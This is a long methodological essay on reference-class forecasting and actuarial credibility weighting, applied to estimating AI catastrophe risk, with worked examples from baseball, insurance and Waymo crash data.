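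Yudkowsky accepted reference classes only when the new case differs from the past cases no more than they differ from one another. Students who expect to finish each month's essay ten days early, but always finish one day early, meet this condition because each essay is like another ball drawn from the same barrel. The condition is close to an everyday description of exchangeability, and he thought that farming and self-improving AI came nowhere near meeting it. He preferred to reason about causes and accept vague predictions.

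One of taw's readers defended longer-range outside views by pointing out that people predicted in the 1890s that coal would run out and in the 1960s that food would, and both times the details seemed to support them. Anyone who had looked at other twenty-year periods since 1800 would have predicted, correctly, that the economy would keep growing. Yudkowsky replied that the examples might be cherry-picked and listed developments that such a forecaster would have missed, including nuclear weapons, powered flight and the internet. But the reader's examples fit Yudkowsky's own condition fairly well, because they compare periods of the same industrial economy. They support using past growth to forecast ordinary growth, but are much weaker evidence about whether a new kind of growth will begin.

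Hanson objected to the charge that he was trying to end the discussion and said he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's detailed arguments. He saw inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum. Outside views use surface features whose value is widely known, while inside views use more abstract concepts and longer chains of inference, which he trusted less. Yudkowsky replied that in cases like this people search for a class that supports what they already believe. If a forecaster picks the class because it agrees with an inside view, the two estimates are not independent, in Boor's terms. Their errors will be highly correlated, so averaging them will increase confidence while improving accuracy very little.

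### Whether extinction by AI has a class at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to putting a number on the risk of extinction by AI. They start from the premise that past cases are a good guide to a new event only if a similar process produces both. This similarity is a matter of degree. Past tosses of a coin are a highly reliable guide to future ones. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which data an insurer uses, which is accurate enough for selling insurance. Political events are harder to forecast because analysts can classify them in so many ways.

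Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave superforecasters their name, thinks reference classes are useful even there. In 2015 no country had ever left the eurozone, so a Greek exit looked unique. Tetlock pointed out that it belonged to several classes, which were, from broadest to narrowest, failed negotiations, countries withdrawing from international agreements, and forced currency conversions. He defends the same approach for the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring.

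Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this may work in politics, but they argue that extinction by AI resembles past events far less than political events do. They name three classes that people have tried: animal extinctions, upheavals such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths. They argue that we can learn nothing from these about whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. They conclude that past cases can offer only qualitative lessons about AI.

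The argument's weak point is treating a less similar class as uninformative. If similarity is a matter of degree, a poor class should normally get a small weight rather than none. But calculating that weight requires an estimate of how wrong the class's rate is likely to be. An insurer can get one by comparing the rates for many groups with their later results, and nobody can do that for extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion agrees with Standard No. 25, under which an actuary should drop data that are not similar and can't be made so.

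Boor is more lenient when claims are rare. Some policies pay only for the part of a loss above a very high threshold, and few customers have ever had a loss that large, so actuaries extrapolate from smaller ones. In one of Boor's examples, losses total $2 million when at most $500,000 of each is counted. According to an industry table, covering losses up to $1 million costs 1.4 times as much as covering them up to $500,000. The estimated cost of the part between the two limits is therefore 0.4 × $2 million, or $800,000. Boor admits that such estimates are probably biased, but the customer's own few large losses are a worse guide.

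Narayanan and Kapoor accept a similar inference for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of huge ones, because the same physical process produces both. For AI, a forecaster would need a reason to think small failures and extinction are related in a similarly regular way. Without one, the forecaster has no equivalent of the lumberyards, which set the size of the adjustment for the framing shops.

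### How the proposed classes score

The table applies Boor's three statistical criteria to four of the classes that people have proposed. The ratings are judgments, not measurements.

| Class | Accuracy | Bias | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in the coming of a new world | Many cases, but no agreed list | Probably too low | Weak |
| Jumps to faster economic growth | Four cases, with poor early data | Unknown | Fairly good |
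| Extinctions after humans arrived | Many species, in very different circumstances | Probably too high | Weak |
| Accidents causing mass deaths | Many cases, none close to extinction | Unknown | Good |

The 0% success rate in taw's class depends on what taw leaves out, even though the class's size makes it look strong. People who correctly expected industry or computers to transform life also believed, in a sense, in the coming of a new world. Including them would raise the rate, but nobody has drawn up a list that would show by how much. The class also could never include a recorded correct prediction of human extinction, because no one would have survived to record it.

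Hanson's class does better on independence, since the figures come from history rather than from theories about AI, but their accuracy is doubtful. Hanson calls the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor" in *Testing My Growth Model*, and acknowledges in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that the thing that grew changes from era to era, from the size of brains to the size of economies. Hanson also used the class to argue that early adopters have gained less of an advantage with each jump, so a single AI in a basement would be unlikely to take over the world. A reader objected that farming and industry were easy to copy, whereas a company can keep an AI's code secret on its own servers. If so, the class is biased on the question of how much advantage early adopters of AI would gain.

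The worried forecasters in the 2023 study could use the large mammals that died out after humans arrived as a reference class. Those animals had not designed humans, could not test them and had no say in what humans wanted. To some extent, people can design AI, test it and influence what it wants, so this class probably overstates the danger to them. It is also only weakly independent of the inside-view argument, which usually relies on the same idea, that a more intelligent species displaces a less intelligent one. If that idea is wrong about AI, both estimates are wrong.

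Accident records don't have that problem, but no accident has come close to killing everyone, so a forecaster would have to extrapolate very far from them. They could still inform part of a forecast, such as how often safety measures fail or how quickly governments respond. Hanson's class could also inform only part of one, because it concerns how fast the economy might grow if AI starts a new era, not whether humans would survive it. A forecaster can't simply average the four classes, because they measure different things: the share of beliefs that came true, the time an economy takes to double, the share of species that died out and the number of people killed in an accident.

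## When the reference classes differ from one another

Suppose a forecaster found several reference classes that all gave rates for the same outcome, such as a new technology causing a disaster of a given size. If the rates ran from 0.1% to 10%, their average would be a weak starting point for the next technology, just as the average finishing time for textbook teams is a poor guide to any one team when the times vary widely.

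The credibility formula makes this precise. For a single case-specific estimate with error variance *v*, it reduces to

Z = *w*/(*w* + *v*)

where *w* is now the variance of the true rates between classes. The weight on the average of the classes, 1 − Z, falls towards zero as *w* grows.

Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, apply this formula to schools in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, a district in North Carolina. They estimate how much each grade of each school raises its pupils' test scores. The true effects vary more among the middle schools than among the elementary schools (a standard deviation of 0.143 against 0.109, on a scale where pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 1), and the middle-school estimates are usually less noisy. A grade's own estimate therefore gets an average weight of 0.94 in the middle schools and 0.81 in the elementary schools. The district has 262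 of these grades, enough to estimate *w* fairly well. A forecaster with a handful of reference classes can estimate it much less reliably, and first has to ask whether the classes belong in one average.

### What exchangeability means

Averaging the classes makes sense if the forecaster judges them exchangeable with one another and with the new case. So far the term has meant that nothing the forecaster knows in advance distinguishes the cases in a way that bears on their rates. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the exact definition. Quantities *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ are exchangeable if

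*p*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ) = *p*(*y*σ(1), …, *y*σ(n))

for every permutation σ, that is, for every way of shuffling the labels. With two classes, A and B, the forecaster must find "A has a rate of 10% and B has 0.1%" exactly as probable as the reverse. Someone who would bet on A being the more dangerous has information that a plain average ignores.

Exchangeable classes can have different rates. Classes with the same rate are *homogeneous*, which is a much stronger condition. Two coins drawn at random from the earlier drawer, where half the coins are fair and half are two-headed, are exchangeable, but one may land heads half the time and the other every time. The between-case variance measures how far a group is from homogeneity.

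Similarity comes in degrees and concerns the cases themselves, while exchangeability concerns what the forecaster knows about them. Picture-framing shops are very similar to art stores, but an insurer who knows that framing shops produce sawdust can't treat the two as exchangeable when estimating the risk of fire. Most real analogies fall short of exchangeability. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who developed the concept in the 1930s, saw it as the limiting case of an analogy between cases, according to *Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2021).

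*Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) points out that exchangeability is also weaker than independence. Suppose someone draws one coin from the drawer and tosses it twice. Heads then tails has the same probability as tails then heads, 1/8, so the tosses are exchangeable. They aren't independent, because a head on the first toss raises the chance of a head on the second from 75% to 83%. Forecasters need this kind of dependence, because past cases can't change a forecast if the forecaster treats them as independent of the new one.

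De Finetti proved that any exchangeable sequence that could continue forever behaves as if a hidden quantity were first drawn from some distribution and each observation were then drawn independently, given that quantity. Credibility theory assumes the same structure when it treats the true rates as draws from a common distribution. A forecaster who judges that the labels carry no information can therefore use this model, but the theorem doesn't show that the judgment is right. According to *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025), exchangeability often fails even for online experiments, where companies test changes to their products.

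People who expect AI to be unusually dangerous usually say that it differs from earlier technologies in some relevant way, such as being able to make its own plans. If they are right, AI isn't exchangeable with the members of the reference class. If the difference clearly raises the risk, the class average is too low as well as imprecise. If the difference could raise or lower the risk, the average doesn't need to change, but it is a less reliable guide to AI, so Z should be higher.

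### Five invented classes

If five reference classes have disaster rates of 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%, the 10% class accounts for most of the variance on an ordinary scale. On a log10 scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 0.1% to 1% is as large as the step from 1% to 10%.

The logarithms of the five rates are −3, −2.52, −2, −1.52 and −1. Their mean is −2.01, which corresponds to a rate of about 1%. The squared distances from the mean add up to 2.5. Dividing this sum by 4, one less than the number of rates because the mean comes from the same data, gives a between-class variance of about 0.63.

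Now suppose an inside-view estimate of the new technology's rate is typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. That is a standard deviation of 1 on the log10 scale, so the error variance is also 1. The weight on the inside view is

Z = 0.625/(0.625 + 1) ≈ 0.38

If the inside view puts the rate at 20%, the combined estimate is about 3.1%.

A critic might argue for dropping the classes with rates of 0.1% and 10% because they aren't comparable. This hardly moves the average but cuts the variance to 0.25, which lowers Z to 0.2 and the combined estimate to 1.8%. The base rate now looks firmer because there is less evidence against it. Discarding classes because their rates are unusual, rather than for a reason that would have applied before seeing the rates, always makes the outside view look stronger than it is.

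Five classes are also too few to estimate the variance precisely. If the logarithms of the true rates follow a bell curve, the sum of squared distances divided by the true variance follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. In that distribution, 95% of values fall between 0.484 and 11.14. Dividing 2.5 by these limits gives a 95% interval for the variance of 0.22 to 5.2, so Z could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.84.

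| Between-class variance | Value | Z | Estimate if the inside view is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| From all five classes | 0.63 | 0.38 | 3.1% |
| From the middle three classes | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.8% |
| Lower end of the 95% interval | 0.22 | 0.18 | 1.7% |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 5.2 | 0.84 | 12% |

The example treats the five rates as exact, but real rates come from limited records and contain noise that an analyst would have to subtract. If each class's rate were typically wrong by a factor of three, the variance would fall to about 0.40 and Z would fall from 0.38 to 0.28. The example also treats the average of the five classes as exact, and allowing for its error raises Z from 0.38 to 0.43. The logarithmic scale permits probabilities above 100%, but repeating the calculation with odds changes Z only to 0.39.

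The assumption that the new technology is exchangeable with the five classes matters more. If the technology might differ from all of them by a further factor of ten, in an unknown direction, its variance rises by 1 and Z becomes 0.62. The example also assumes that the inside view has no systematic bias and that its errors have a known typical size and are unrelated to the errors of the average.

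### Stein's paradox

A famous result in statistics seems to make exchangeability unnecessary. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) illustrates it with 18 major league baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season. Roberto Clemente had the best record, with hits in 40% of his attempts, and the group average was 26.5%. Efron and Morris predicted each player's success over the rest of the season, first from his own record alone and then by shrinking that record about four fifths of the way towards the group average. On the transformed scale they used, the total squared error was 17.56 without shrinkage and 5.01 with it. Shrinkage gave the better prediction for 15 of the 18 players.

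A theorem that grew out of Charles Stein's work in the 1950s applies when estimating four or more quantities from independent, normally distributed measurements with the same known variance. Shrinking the measurements towards their average by the right amount lowers the expected total squared error, whatever the true values are and even if the quantities are unrelated.

*The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, by Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, discusses an example in which the statistician estimates the share of cars in Chicago that are foreign together with the 18 batting averages. If 40% of a sample of cars are foreign, the average of the 19 numbers is about 27%, so the estimate for the cars moves down from 40%. But the statistician could just as well have recorded that 60% of the cars were domestic, and that estimate would move down too. Someone who did both would conclude that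 less than 40% of the cars are foreign and less than 60% are domestic.

The theorem still holds here because it concerns the total error over all 19 quantities and doesn't guarantee a better estimate of any one of them. Vassend and colleagues also note that the reduction in total error is small when the true values are far apart. A baseball manager may well care about the total over a whole team, but someone forecasting AI cares about one number and doesn't benefit if shrinkage makes that number worse while improving the estimates for several older technologies. So Stein's result doesn't justify averaging an AI estimate with whatever statistics happen to be available.

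According to *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026), shrinkage is most likely to harm the estimate for a single case when that estimate is already precise or the average is far from the case's true value. Shrinkage lowers the expected squared error for a case only if its true value is within √(2 + *v*/*w*) between-case standard deviations of the average, where *v* is the sampling variance of the case's own estimate and *w* is the variance between cases.

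In the example with five classes, *v*/*w* is 1.6, so the limit is about 1.9 standard deviations. This is 1.5 units on the log10 scale, or a factor of about 32. Combining the two views therefore does better than the inside view alone if the new technology's true rate is between roughly 0.03% and 31%, and worse outside that range. A person convinced that the true rate is 90% can accept this mathematics and still refuse to shrink the estimate. The rates in the five classes can't prove this person wrong, because the dispute is over whether the new technology resembles those classes.

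### Which cases to combine

Clemente was one of the three players for whom shrinkage gave a worse prediction. It lowered his estimate from 40% to 29%, but he later succeeded 34.6% of the time. Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, calls this the "Clemente problem". Baseball fans already knew from earlier seasons that he was an exceptional hitter, so he was not exchangeable with the rest, and shrinkage pulled his estimate too far toward those of less talented players. *Heterogeneity-adaptive shrinkage estimation and inference for linear panel models* (2026) points out that standard models easily make this kind of mistake because they give a low prior probability to a case that lies far from the others.

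One remedy is to cap how far shrinkage can move any estimate. Efron and Morris tried a cap of about two thirds of a standard deviation of a player's record, which brought Clemente's prediction to 35.1%, very close to the truth. But the cap also applied to Thurman Munson, who started with 17.8% and later reached 31.6%. Full shrinkage would have raised his estimate to 24.4%, and the cap held it at 21.8%. Across all players, full shrinkage reduced the total squared error by a factor of 3.5, and capped shrinkage reduced it by a factor of 3.0. A cap limits the shrinkage of genuine outliers but also of some results that were mostly luck, and Clemente and Munson looked like the same kind of case on early data alone.

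The alternative is to choose the reference class more carefully. Efron describes a study that scanned the brains of six dyslexic children and six others at 15,443 points to find where the two groups differed. An analysis of all the points together found 198 that did. When Efron analyzed the front and back halves of the brain separately, by the same standard, the front half had 281 and the back half none. He didn't claim to know which analysis was correct. The line between the halves was arbitrary, and most of the 281 points came from one crest in a wavelike pattern running through the brain.

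*Simultaneous inference* (2008), Efron's paper on when to combine problems, gives a large number of cases as the best reason for analyzing them together, because the method must estimate the distribution of true values from them. But in *Rejoinder*, Efron (2008) warns that the right group is not always "All the ones the investigator put on my desk". A forecaster who narrows the group to make it more relevant has fewer cases for estimating *w*, and there is no general formula for how narrow the group should be.

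### Adjusting for known differences

If a forecaster knows how the cases differ, throwing some of them out wastes information. Other methods keep all the cases and adjust for the differences, but these methods all require more data.

A forecaster can measure the relevant features, called *covariates*, and adjust for them. Efron gives the example of a possible kidney donor aged 55. A laboratory had tested the kidneys of 157 healthy volunteers, only one of whom was 55. That volunteer scored −0.01, but scores fall with age, and a straight line fitted to all of them predicts −1.46 for a 55-year-old. Most statisticians would trust the line's prediction because it also uses the other 156 volunteers' scores, adjusted to age 55. Exchangeability then has to hold only for the differences between people's scores and the scores predicted for their ages.

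Fitting a line across reference classes reliably takes many classes. With five classes and one covariate, such as how fast each technology spread, the fit uses two of the five degrees of freedom. The upper end of the 95% interval for the remaining variance would be about 43 times the lower end, compared with 23 times without the covariate. Adding two or three more covariates could fit the five rates almost perfectly even if the covariates had no predictive value.

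Another approach is to sort the classes into families and assume exchangeability only within each family. De Finetti called this *partial exchangeability*, and *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) says he regarded it as a kind of reasoning by analogy. A forecaster might group chemical technologies together and digital ones together, then shrink each class's estimate towards its family's average and each family's average towards the overall average. Actuaries do much the same when they combine a class, its rate group and the grand total. The difficulty is that every level has its own variance to estimate. With only two families, the variance between them has to be estimated from a single difference, and the upper end of its 95% interval is about 5,000 times the lower end.

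The families themselves can come from the data if there are enough of them. Van Rijn, Weber and Merz (2026), in *Credibility Clustering for Experience Rating*, sort sectors of the economy into risk groups for life insurance that employers buy for their workers. Deaths among people of working age are rare, so a small sector often has none. A standard sorting method puts such a sector in the safest group, and a single death the next year can move it to the most dangerous one. Van Rijn and colleagues avoid this by shrinking each sector's record before sorting. Without that step, the groups partly reflect luck, and so can reference classes that a forecaster builds around the outcomes of a few past events.

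The third approach weights each past case by its similarity to the new one. *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies* (Billot, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) introduces it with the example of a physician estimating how a treatment will turn out for a new patient. The probability of an outcome is the total similarity weight of the past patients who had that outcome, divided by the total weight of all past patients.

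Suppose a treatment can lead to full recovery, partial recovery or no change, and that four past patients were much like the new one. Three of those four recovered fully, as did three of six less similar patients. If each of the six counts for a quarter as much as each of the four, the chance of full recovery is (3 + 0.75)/(4 + 1.5), or about 68%. Using only the four most similar patients would give 75%, and treating all ten alike would give 60%. Weighting patients by similarity avoids having to decide who belongs in the reference class.

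Billot and colleagues derive the rule from two main conditions. First, the order of the cases in the database makes no difference. This is close to exchangeability, but cases can still differ in their recorded features, including when they occurred. Second, combining two databases must give a probability between those that each gives separately. Apart from a technical exception, any method that meets both conditions is a similarity-weighted average of the probabilities estimated from each case alone. Two more assumptions lead to the physician's rule.

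One of these is that an outcome that has never occurred gets a probability of zero. The paper defends this for large databases, but it makes the simple rule unusable for a question like human extinction, where the outcome cannot be in the record. The theorem also requires at least three possible outcomes, though related work covers the case of two. Most importantly, the theorem doesn't specify how similar any two cases are, which Billot and colleagues regard as an empirical question that should be settled using past data. That works for physicians, who see many patients, but the second condition becomes implausible when people's idea of similarity changes as they learn from the data.

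Weighting by similarity also makes an average noisier than a plain average of the same data. In the invented example, the weighted average of ten patients is about as noisy as a plain average of seven. If a forecaster gave five reference classes the weights 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.1, the weighted average would be about as noisy as a plain average of three classes.

### Driverless cars in four cities

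Jang (2026) tested these methods on an AI system, though a narrow one, in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. Waymo runs driverless taxis, and an insurer who covers them in a new city has to set a price before any local record exists. The paper studied how far experience in one city carries over to another. The "operational design domain" in the title is the set of conditions in which a self-driving system is meant to operate.

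Jang counted 648 crashes that Waymo reported to the American road safety regulator between June 2025 and April 2026, all with the automated system driving. Waymo's published mileage suggests its cars drove about 116 million miles in the four cities over that time. Jang first applied the ordinary Bühlmann–Straub formula, with miles as the measure of exposure.

| City | Crashes | Million miles | Crashes per million miles | Z | Credibility estimate |
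|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 0.39 | 6.1 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 4.4 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 0.32 | 6.1 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 0.12 | 6.1 |

The average is 5.59 crashes per million miles. The weights imply a credibility constant of about 56 million miles, more than Waymo had driven in any one of the four cities. Austin's own rate is the highest, but it gets so little weight that the city's estimate is the same as those for San Francisco and Los Angeles.

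The weights are low for a data set with hundreds of crashes. If crashes were independent events at a constant rate in each city, a rough calculation from the table would put Z above 0.9 in every city. Jang instead estimated the process variance from the differences between software versions and between quarters within each city, and this variance was much larger than a constant rate would produce. More crashes of the same kind would do little to change that. Because the rates changed over the period, a city's average is a less precise guide to its underlying risk than one would expect from the number of crashes.

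Jang then compared models by hiding one city at a time and predicting its crashes from the other three. He scored each model by its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual number of crashes, so scores closer to zero are better. A model that put all the cities into a single pool (*complete pooling*) scored −133 in total, while one that let the cities differ but treated them as exchangeable (*partial pooling*) scored −28.

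Phoenix accounts for most of the gap. At the other three cities' combined rate of 7.4 crashes per million miles, Phoenix would have had about 345 crashes, but it had 134. Complete pooling gives such a result almost no probability because it assumes that Phoenix has the same crash rate as the other cities. Partial pooling also used no data from Phoenix, so its estimate could not reflect the city's unusually low rate. Its advantage probably came mainly from a wider range of predictions. Allowing for differences among past cases may improve a forecast for a new case more than changing its central estimate would.

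One part of the study replaced exchangeability, which treats all the cities alike, with a measure of similarity that a computer learned from maps, census data and the crash records of human drivers. This gave no detectable gain. The model with learned similarity scored −30.2, slightly worse than the model that assumed exchangeability, and two simpler measures of similarity did no better. The learned measure rated Austin and Phoenix as very similar, at 0.91 on a scale where 1 means identical, but they had the highest and lowest crash rates of the four cities. Four cities are too few to tell much about whether the measure is useful.

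To find out how much data would be enough, Jang simulated cities whose crash rates followed the learned similarities. Even then, with 648 crashes in four cities, about a quarter of the simulated comparisons showed no advantage for the correct model. The main source of noise was which four cities were in the sample, not the number of crashes. Assuming 40 crashes per city, a study would need about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of favoring the learned measure over a simpler one. Those twelve cities would be more informative than the four real ones, even with only 480 crashes in total.

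The forecasts for cities where the study had no usable record show the same shortage. For Miami, the 95% interval runs from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a factor of about 250. The central estimates for Miami, Boston and Denver are between 0.7 and 1.2, well below the rate in any of the four observed cities. This is probably because the model attributes most of the observed crash rate to the main software version, which these forecasts seem to leave out.

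Software versions appeared to differ more than cities did. The estimated standard deviation on a logarithmic scale was 1.02 between versions and 0.38 between cities, or factors of about 2.8 and 1.5. But there were only three versions, and about 99% of the crash records came from one of them, so the comparison depends on a handful of crashes. The result is still a reasonable warning for insurers, who usually assume that what they insure changes slowly. Jang also cautions that the data include every reported crash, regardless of fault, and that crashes are more than ten times as frequent as liability claims.

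### Why more events don't help

The study had many crashes but few cities, and forecasters who use reference classes for AI are likely to face a similar imbalance. A class of industrial accidents might contain thousands of events, which can make the estimated rate for that class very precise. But the whole class is only one data point for estimating how much rates differ between classes.

The example with five classes assumed that every rate was exact, as if each came from unlimited data, and the 95% interval for Z still ran from 0.18 to 0.84. Only more classes would narrow it. If the estimated variance stayed at 0.63, the interval would run from 0.24 to 0.64 with twelve classes and from 0.28 to 0.53 with thirty.

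A forecaster could reach twelve classes by splitting the existing ones, for example by dividing industrial accidents into chemical plants, mines and dams. This helps only if the new classes differ from one another about as much as AI might differ from them. Chemical plants and mines have more in common with each other than either has with AI, so the variance between them is probably too small, and using it would give the base rate too much weight. Without many classes that differ this much, the forecaster has to choose *w* by judgment, as Whitney's committee chose K in 1918.

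## Treating an inside-view argument as data

The example with five classes used an assumed error variance of 1 for the inside view. An insurer can estimate the scatter in a firm's record by comparing one year with another, but an inside view is usually a single model or argument, so its error variance can't be estimated this way.

The formula doesn't strictly require repeated observations, though. A firm's record gets more weight with more years of data only because the extra years make its average more accurate. A forecaster can use any other estimate in place of the record if they can judge how large the estimate's error is likely to be, whether it tends to be too high or too low, and how strongly its errors correlate with those of the outside view.

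Bordley (2014), in *Reference Class Forecasting*, based a prior on a reference class and treated a statistical model's forecast of an employee benefit association's health costs as new evidence. The combined forecast had a lower variance and a smaller error than either forecast alone. Adding evidence to a prior usually lowers the variance, so the smaller error is better evidence that the method worked, though only in one case. Health costs also recur every year, so an analyst can find out how large a model's errors usually are. Analysts have no comparable way to check an argument about what superintelligent AI would do.

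### Moving a hunch towards the average

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977; published as a paper in 1979) proposed a correction for forecasts based on impressions. In one example, an editor reads a novel manuscript and says only one in twenty recent books of its type was more impressive. If asked to predict its sales, the editor would probably put the novel in the top 5%. But sales are hard to predict, and many books that impress editors sell poorly.

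Under the procedure, the editor chooses a reference class and estimates its average and spread. The editor then makes an intuitive forecast, judges how predictable sales are, and moves the forecast towards the class average. Kahneman and Tversky measure predictability by the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, here called *c*. The corrected forecast is

class average + *c* × (intuitive forecast − class average)

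They write that the distance from the average "should be reduced by a factor of" the correlation. Their arithmetic shows that a correlation of 0.6 keeps 60% of the distance, though the phrase could be read as removing 60%. If the editor expects sales of 12,000 and the class averages 4,000, the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800.

The 0.6 comes from an estimate of how often the editor could correctly guess which of two manuscripts would sell more. If the estimate is 80%, doubling it and subtracting 1 gives 0.6. Kahneman and Tversky call this a crude approximation. If forecasts and outcomes both follow bell curves, getting 80% of pairs right implies a correlation of 0.81, which would raise the corrected forecast to about 10,500. Kahneman and Tversky also warn that experts may overestimate their own foresight, because they remember the times a strong first impression proved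 right.

Corrected forecasts almost never predict anything exceptional, and an expert might object to them for that reason. Kahneman and Tversky accept this limitation because a fallible forecaster who keeps predicting exceptional outcomes will get a few right and wrongly predict many others. They think the few correct predictions don't justify the false ones in most situations. The false predictions may be more acceptable when a false alarm does little harm and a missed disaster does a great deal, but people can take precautions against such a disaster while still forecasting it as unlikely.

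The procedure also corrects the range of a forecast. Under standard assumptions, the range for one case should be √(1 − *c*²) times the range for the class, so a correlation *c* of 0.4 narrows the range by only 8%. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) describes a stricter version for large construction projects, *reference class forecasting*, in which planners move the promoters' best guess towards the class average and widen its range to that of the whole class. Using the full range means setting *c* to zero in Kahneman and Tversky's formula, as if the project's details had no predictive value.

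In 1977, Kahneman and Tversky said that nobody had evaluated their procedure systematically. They also thought that some problems were "essentially unique", such as predicting when researchers would find a cure for leukemia, and that experts on these had only the details of the case to use. Sometimes it helps to predict a different quantity. Development costs for two unrelated products may be impossible to compare, but the percentages by which the projects exceed their budgets are easier to compare, because they depend on how realistically people plan.

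### The correlation or its square

Kahneman and Tversky's weight looks like Z, but the two are equal only under certain conditions. In general, the best straight-line correction multiplies the distance from the average by

*c* × (standard deviation of outcomes)/(standard deviation of forecasts)

The editor matches the top 5% of impressions with the top 5% of sales, so the forecasts have the same standard deviation as actual sales. The weight is therefore *c*.

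Credibility theory assumes a different kind of estimate, equal to the true value plus independent noise. If the true values have variance *w* and the noise has variance *v*, the estimates have variance *w* + *v*, so they vary more than the true values. The correlation *c* between the estimates and the true values is √(*w*/(*w* + *v*)), and the weight on the estimate is *w*/(*w* + *v*), or *c*². With a correlation of 0.6, the weight is 0.36 and the forecast for the novel is 6,880 copies.

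An editor who had already allowed for the unpredictability of sales would make forecasts that varied less than actual sales. If the allowance was exactly right, the forecasts' standard deviation would be *c* times that of sales and the weight would be 1, so shrinking them again would be a mistake.

The same forecast of 12,000 copies, with the same correlation, can therefore become 6,880, 8,800 or 12,000. To find out whether an expert has just matched sales to impressions, Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking what share of manuscripts would have been more impressive and what share of books sell more than 12,000 copies. If the answers are about the same, the expert hasn't adjusted the forecast for the imperfect correlation.

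People who quote probabilities of an AI catastrophe rarely explain how they reached them. Someone who says 20% may have started from an argument that pointed to 60% and lowered the figure because technologies rarely cause catastrophes. A reader who averages that 20% with a base rate counts the base rate twice.

### Asking forecasters how wrong they might be

Without a record of errors, we can estimate *v* by asking the forecaster for a range, but people's ranges tend to be too narrow. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people are 98% sure a range contains the right answer, the answer typically falls outside it more than a quarter of the time, instead of 2%. Weather forecasters did much better with the next day's temperature, probably because they often see similar conditions and soon learn what followed.

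If errors follow a bell curve and a forecaster's 98% ranges miss a quarter of the time, the true standard deviation is about twice what the forecaster thinks, so the variance is about four times as large. In the example with five classes, replacing the inside view's error variance of 1 with 4.1 lowers Z from 0.38 to 0.13. An inside view of 20% then gives a combined estimate of about 1.5% instead of 3.1%.

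A forecast can also be biased. Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains how selection causes bias even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose someone chooses among ten equally good options by picking the one with the highest estimate. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, that estimate will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that informal comparisons involve a similar process. Arguments about AI probably go through a similar selection, because striking conclusions attract more attention than dull ones, so a reader may see only the most alarming arguments or only the most reassuring.

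### A formula for any two estimates

In *Credibility Based on Accuracy*, Boor (1992) derived a formula for weighting any two estimates, whatever their source. It uses three quantities: *r*, *s* and *d*. As before, *r* and *s* are the typical sizes of the two errors, here for the inside view and the outside view respectively. The typical difference between the two estimates is *d* (the square root of their average squared difference).

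With a weight of Z on the inside view, the expected squared error of the combined estimate is

Z²*r*² + (1 − Z)²*s*² + 2Z(1 − Z)*m*

where *m* is the average product of the two errors. The derivation of the usual formula could drop this last term, because the errors were unrelated. Boor keeps it and finds *m* indirectly. Both errors are measured from the same true value, so subtracting one estimate from the other cancels the truth and leaves the difference between the errors. This means that *d*² = *r*² + *s*² − 2*m*. Substituting for *m* and simplifying gives

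expected squared error = Z*r*² + (1 − Z)*s*² − Z(1 − Z)*d*²

The first two terms are a weighted average of the squared errors, and the third is the benefit of combining. For given errors, the benefit is larger when the estimates differ more, because more of their errors cancel. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Z = (*s*² − *r*² + *d*²)/(2*d*²)

Suppose the inside view's typical error is 2, the outside view's is 3, and the two views typically differ by 3. Then Z = (9 − 4 + 9)/18, or about 0.78. The combined estimate has a typical error of about 1.89, only slightly better than the inside view's 2. If the errors were independent, *d* would be about 3.6, Z would be 0.69, and the combined estimate's typical error would be 1.66.

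The usual credibility formula, *n*/(*n* + K), is a special case of Boor's. If the record has squared error *v*/*n*, the group average has squared error *w*, and the errors are independent, then *d*² = *w* + *v*/*n* and Boor's formula reduces to the usual one.

A forecaster can use the formula with errors measured against actual outcomes instead of true values, because the luck in each outcome adds the same amount to both squared errors and cancels in the subtraction. But all three quantities are averages over many cases. With a single question about AI, the forecaster has only one difference between the two views and can't measure either view's error until the answer is known.

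Even a real record can mislead. Boor describes a medium-sized business whose insurance claims cost 40 to 50% of its premiums in most years and more than 100% once every five to ten years. After four years without a large loss, the business's own record seems to predict its claims much better than the industry's rate does. Measured accuracy is weak evidence about rare disasters until the record is long enough to include some or the insurer pools many similar businesses.

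Boor's squared errors include bias as well as scatter, so a biased estimate automatically gets less weight. If a forecaster knows the size of the bias, it is better to subtract it before calculating the weight.

### Views that share their mistakes

The same formula can use ρ, the correlation between the two errors, in place of the difference between the estimates:

Z = (*s*² − ρ*rs*)/(*r*² + *s*² − 2ρ*rs*)

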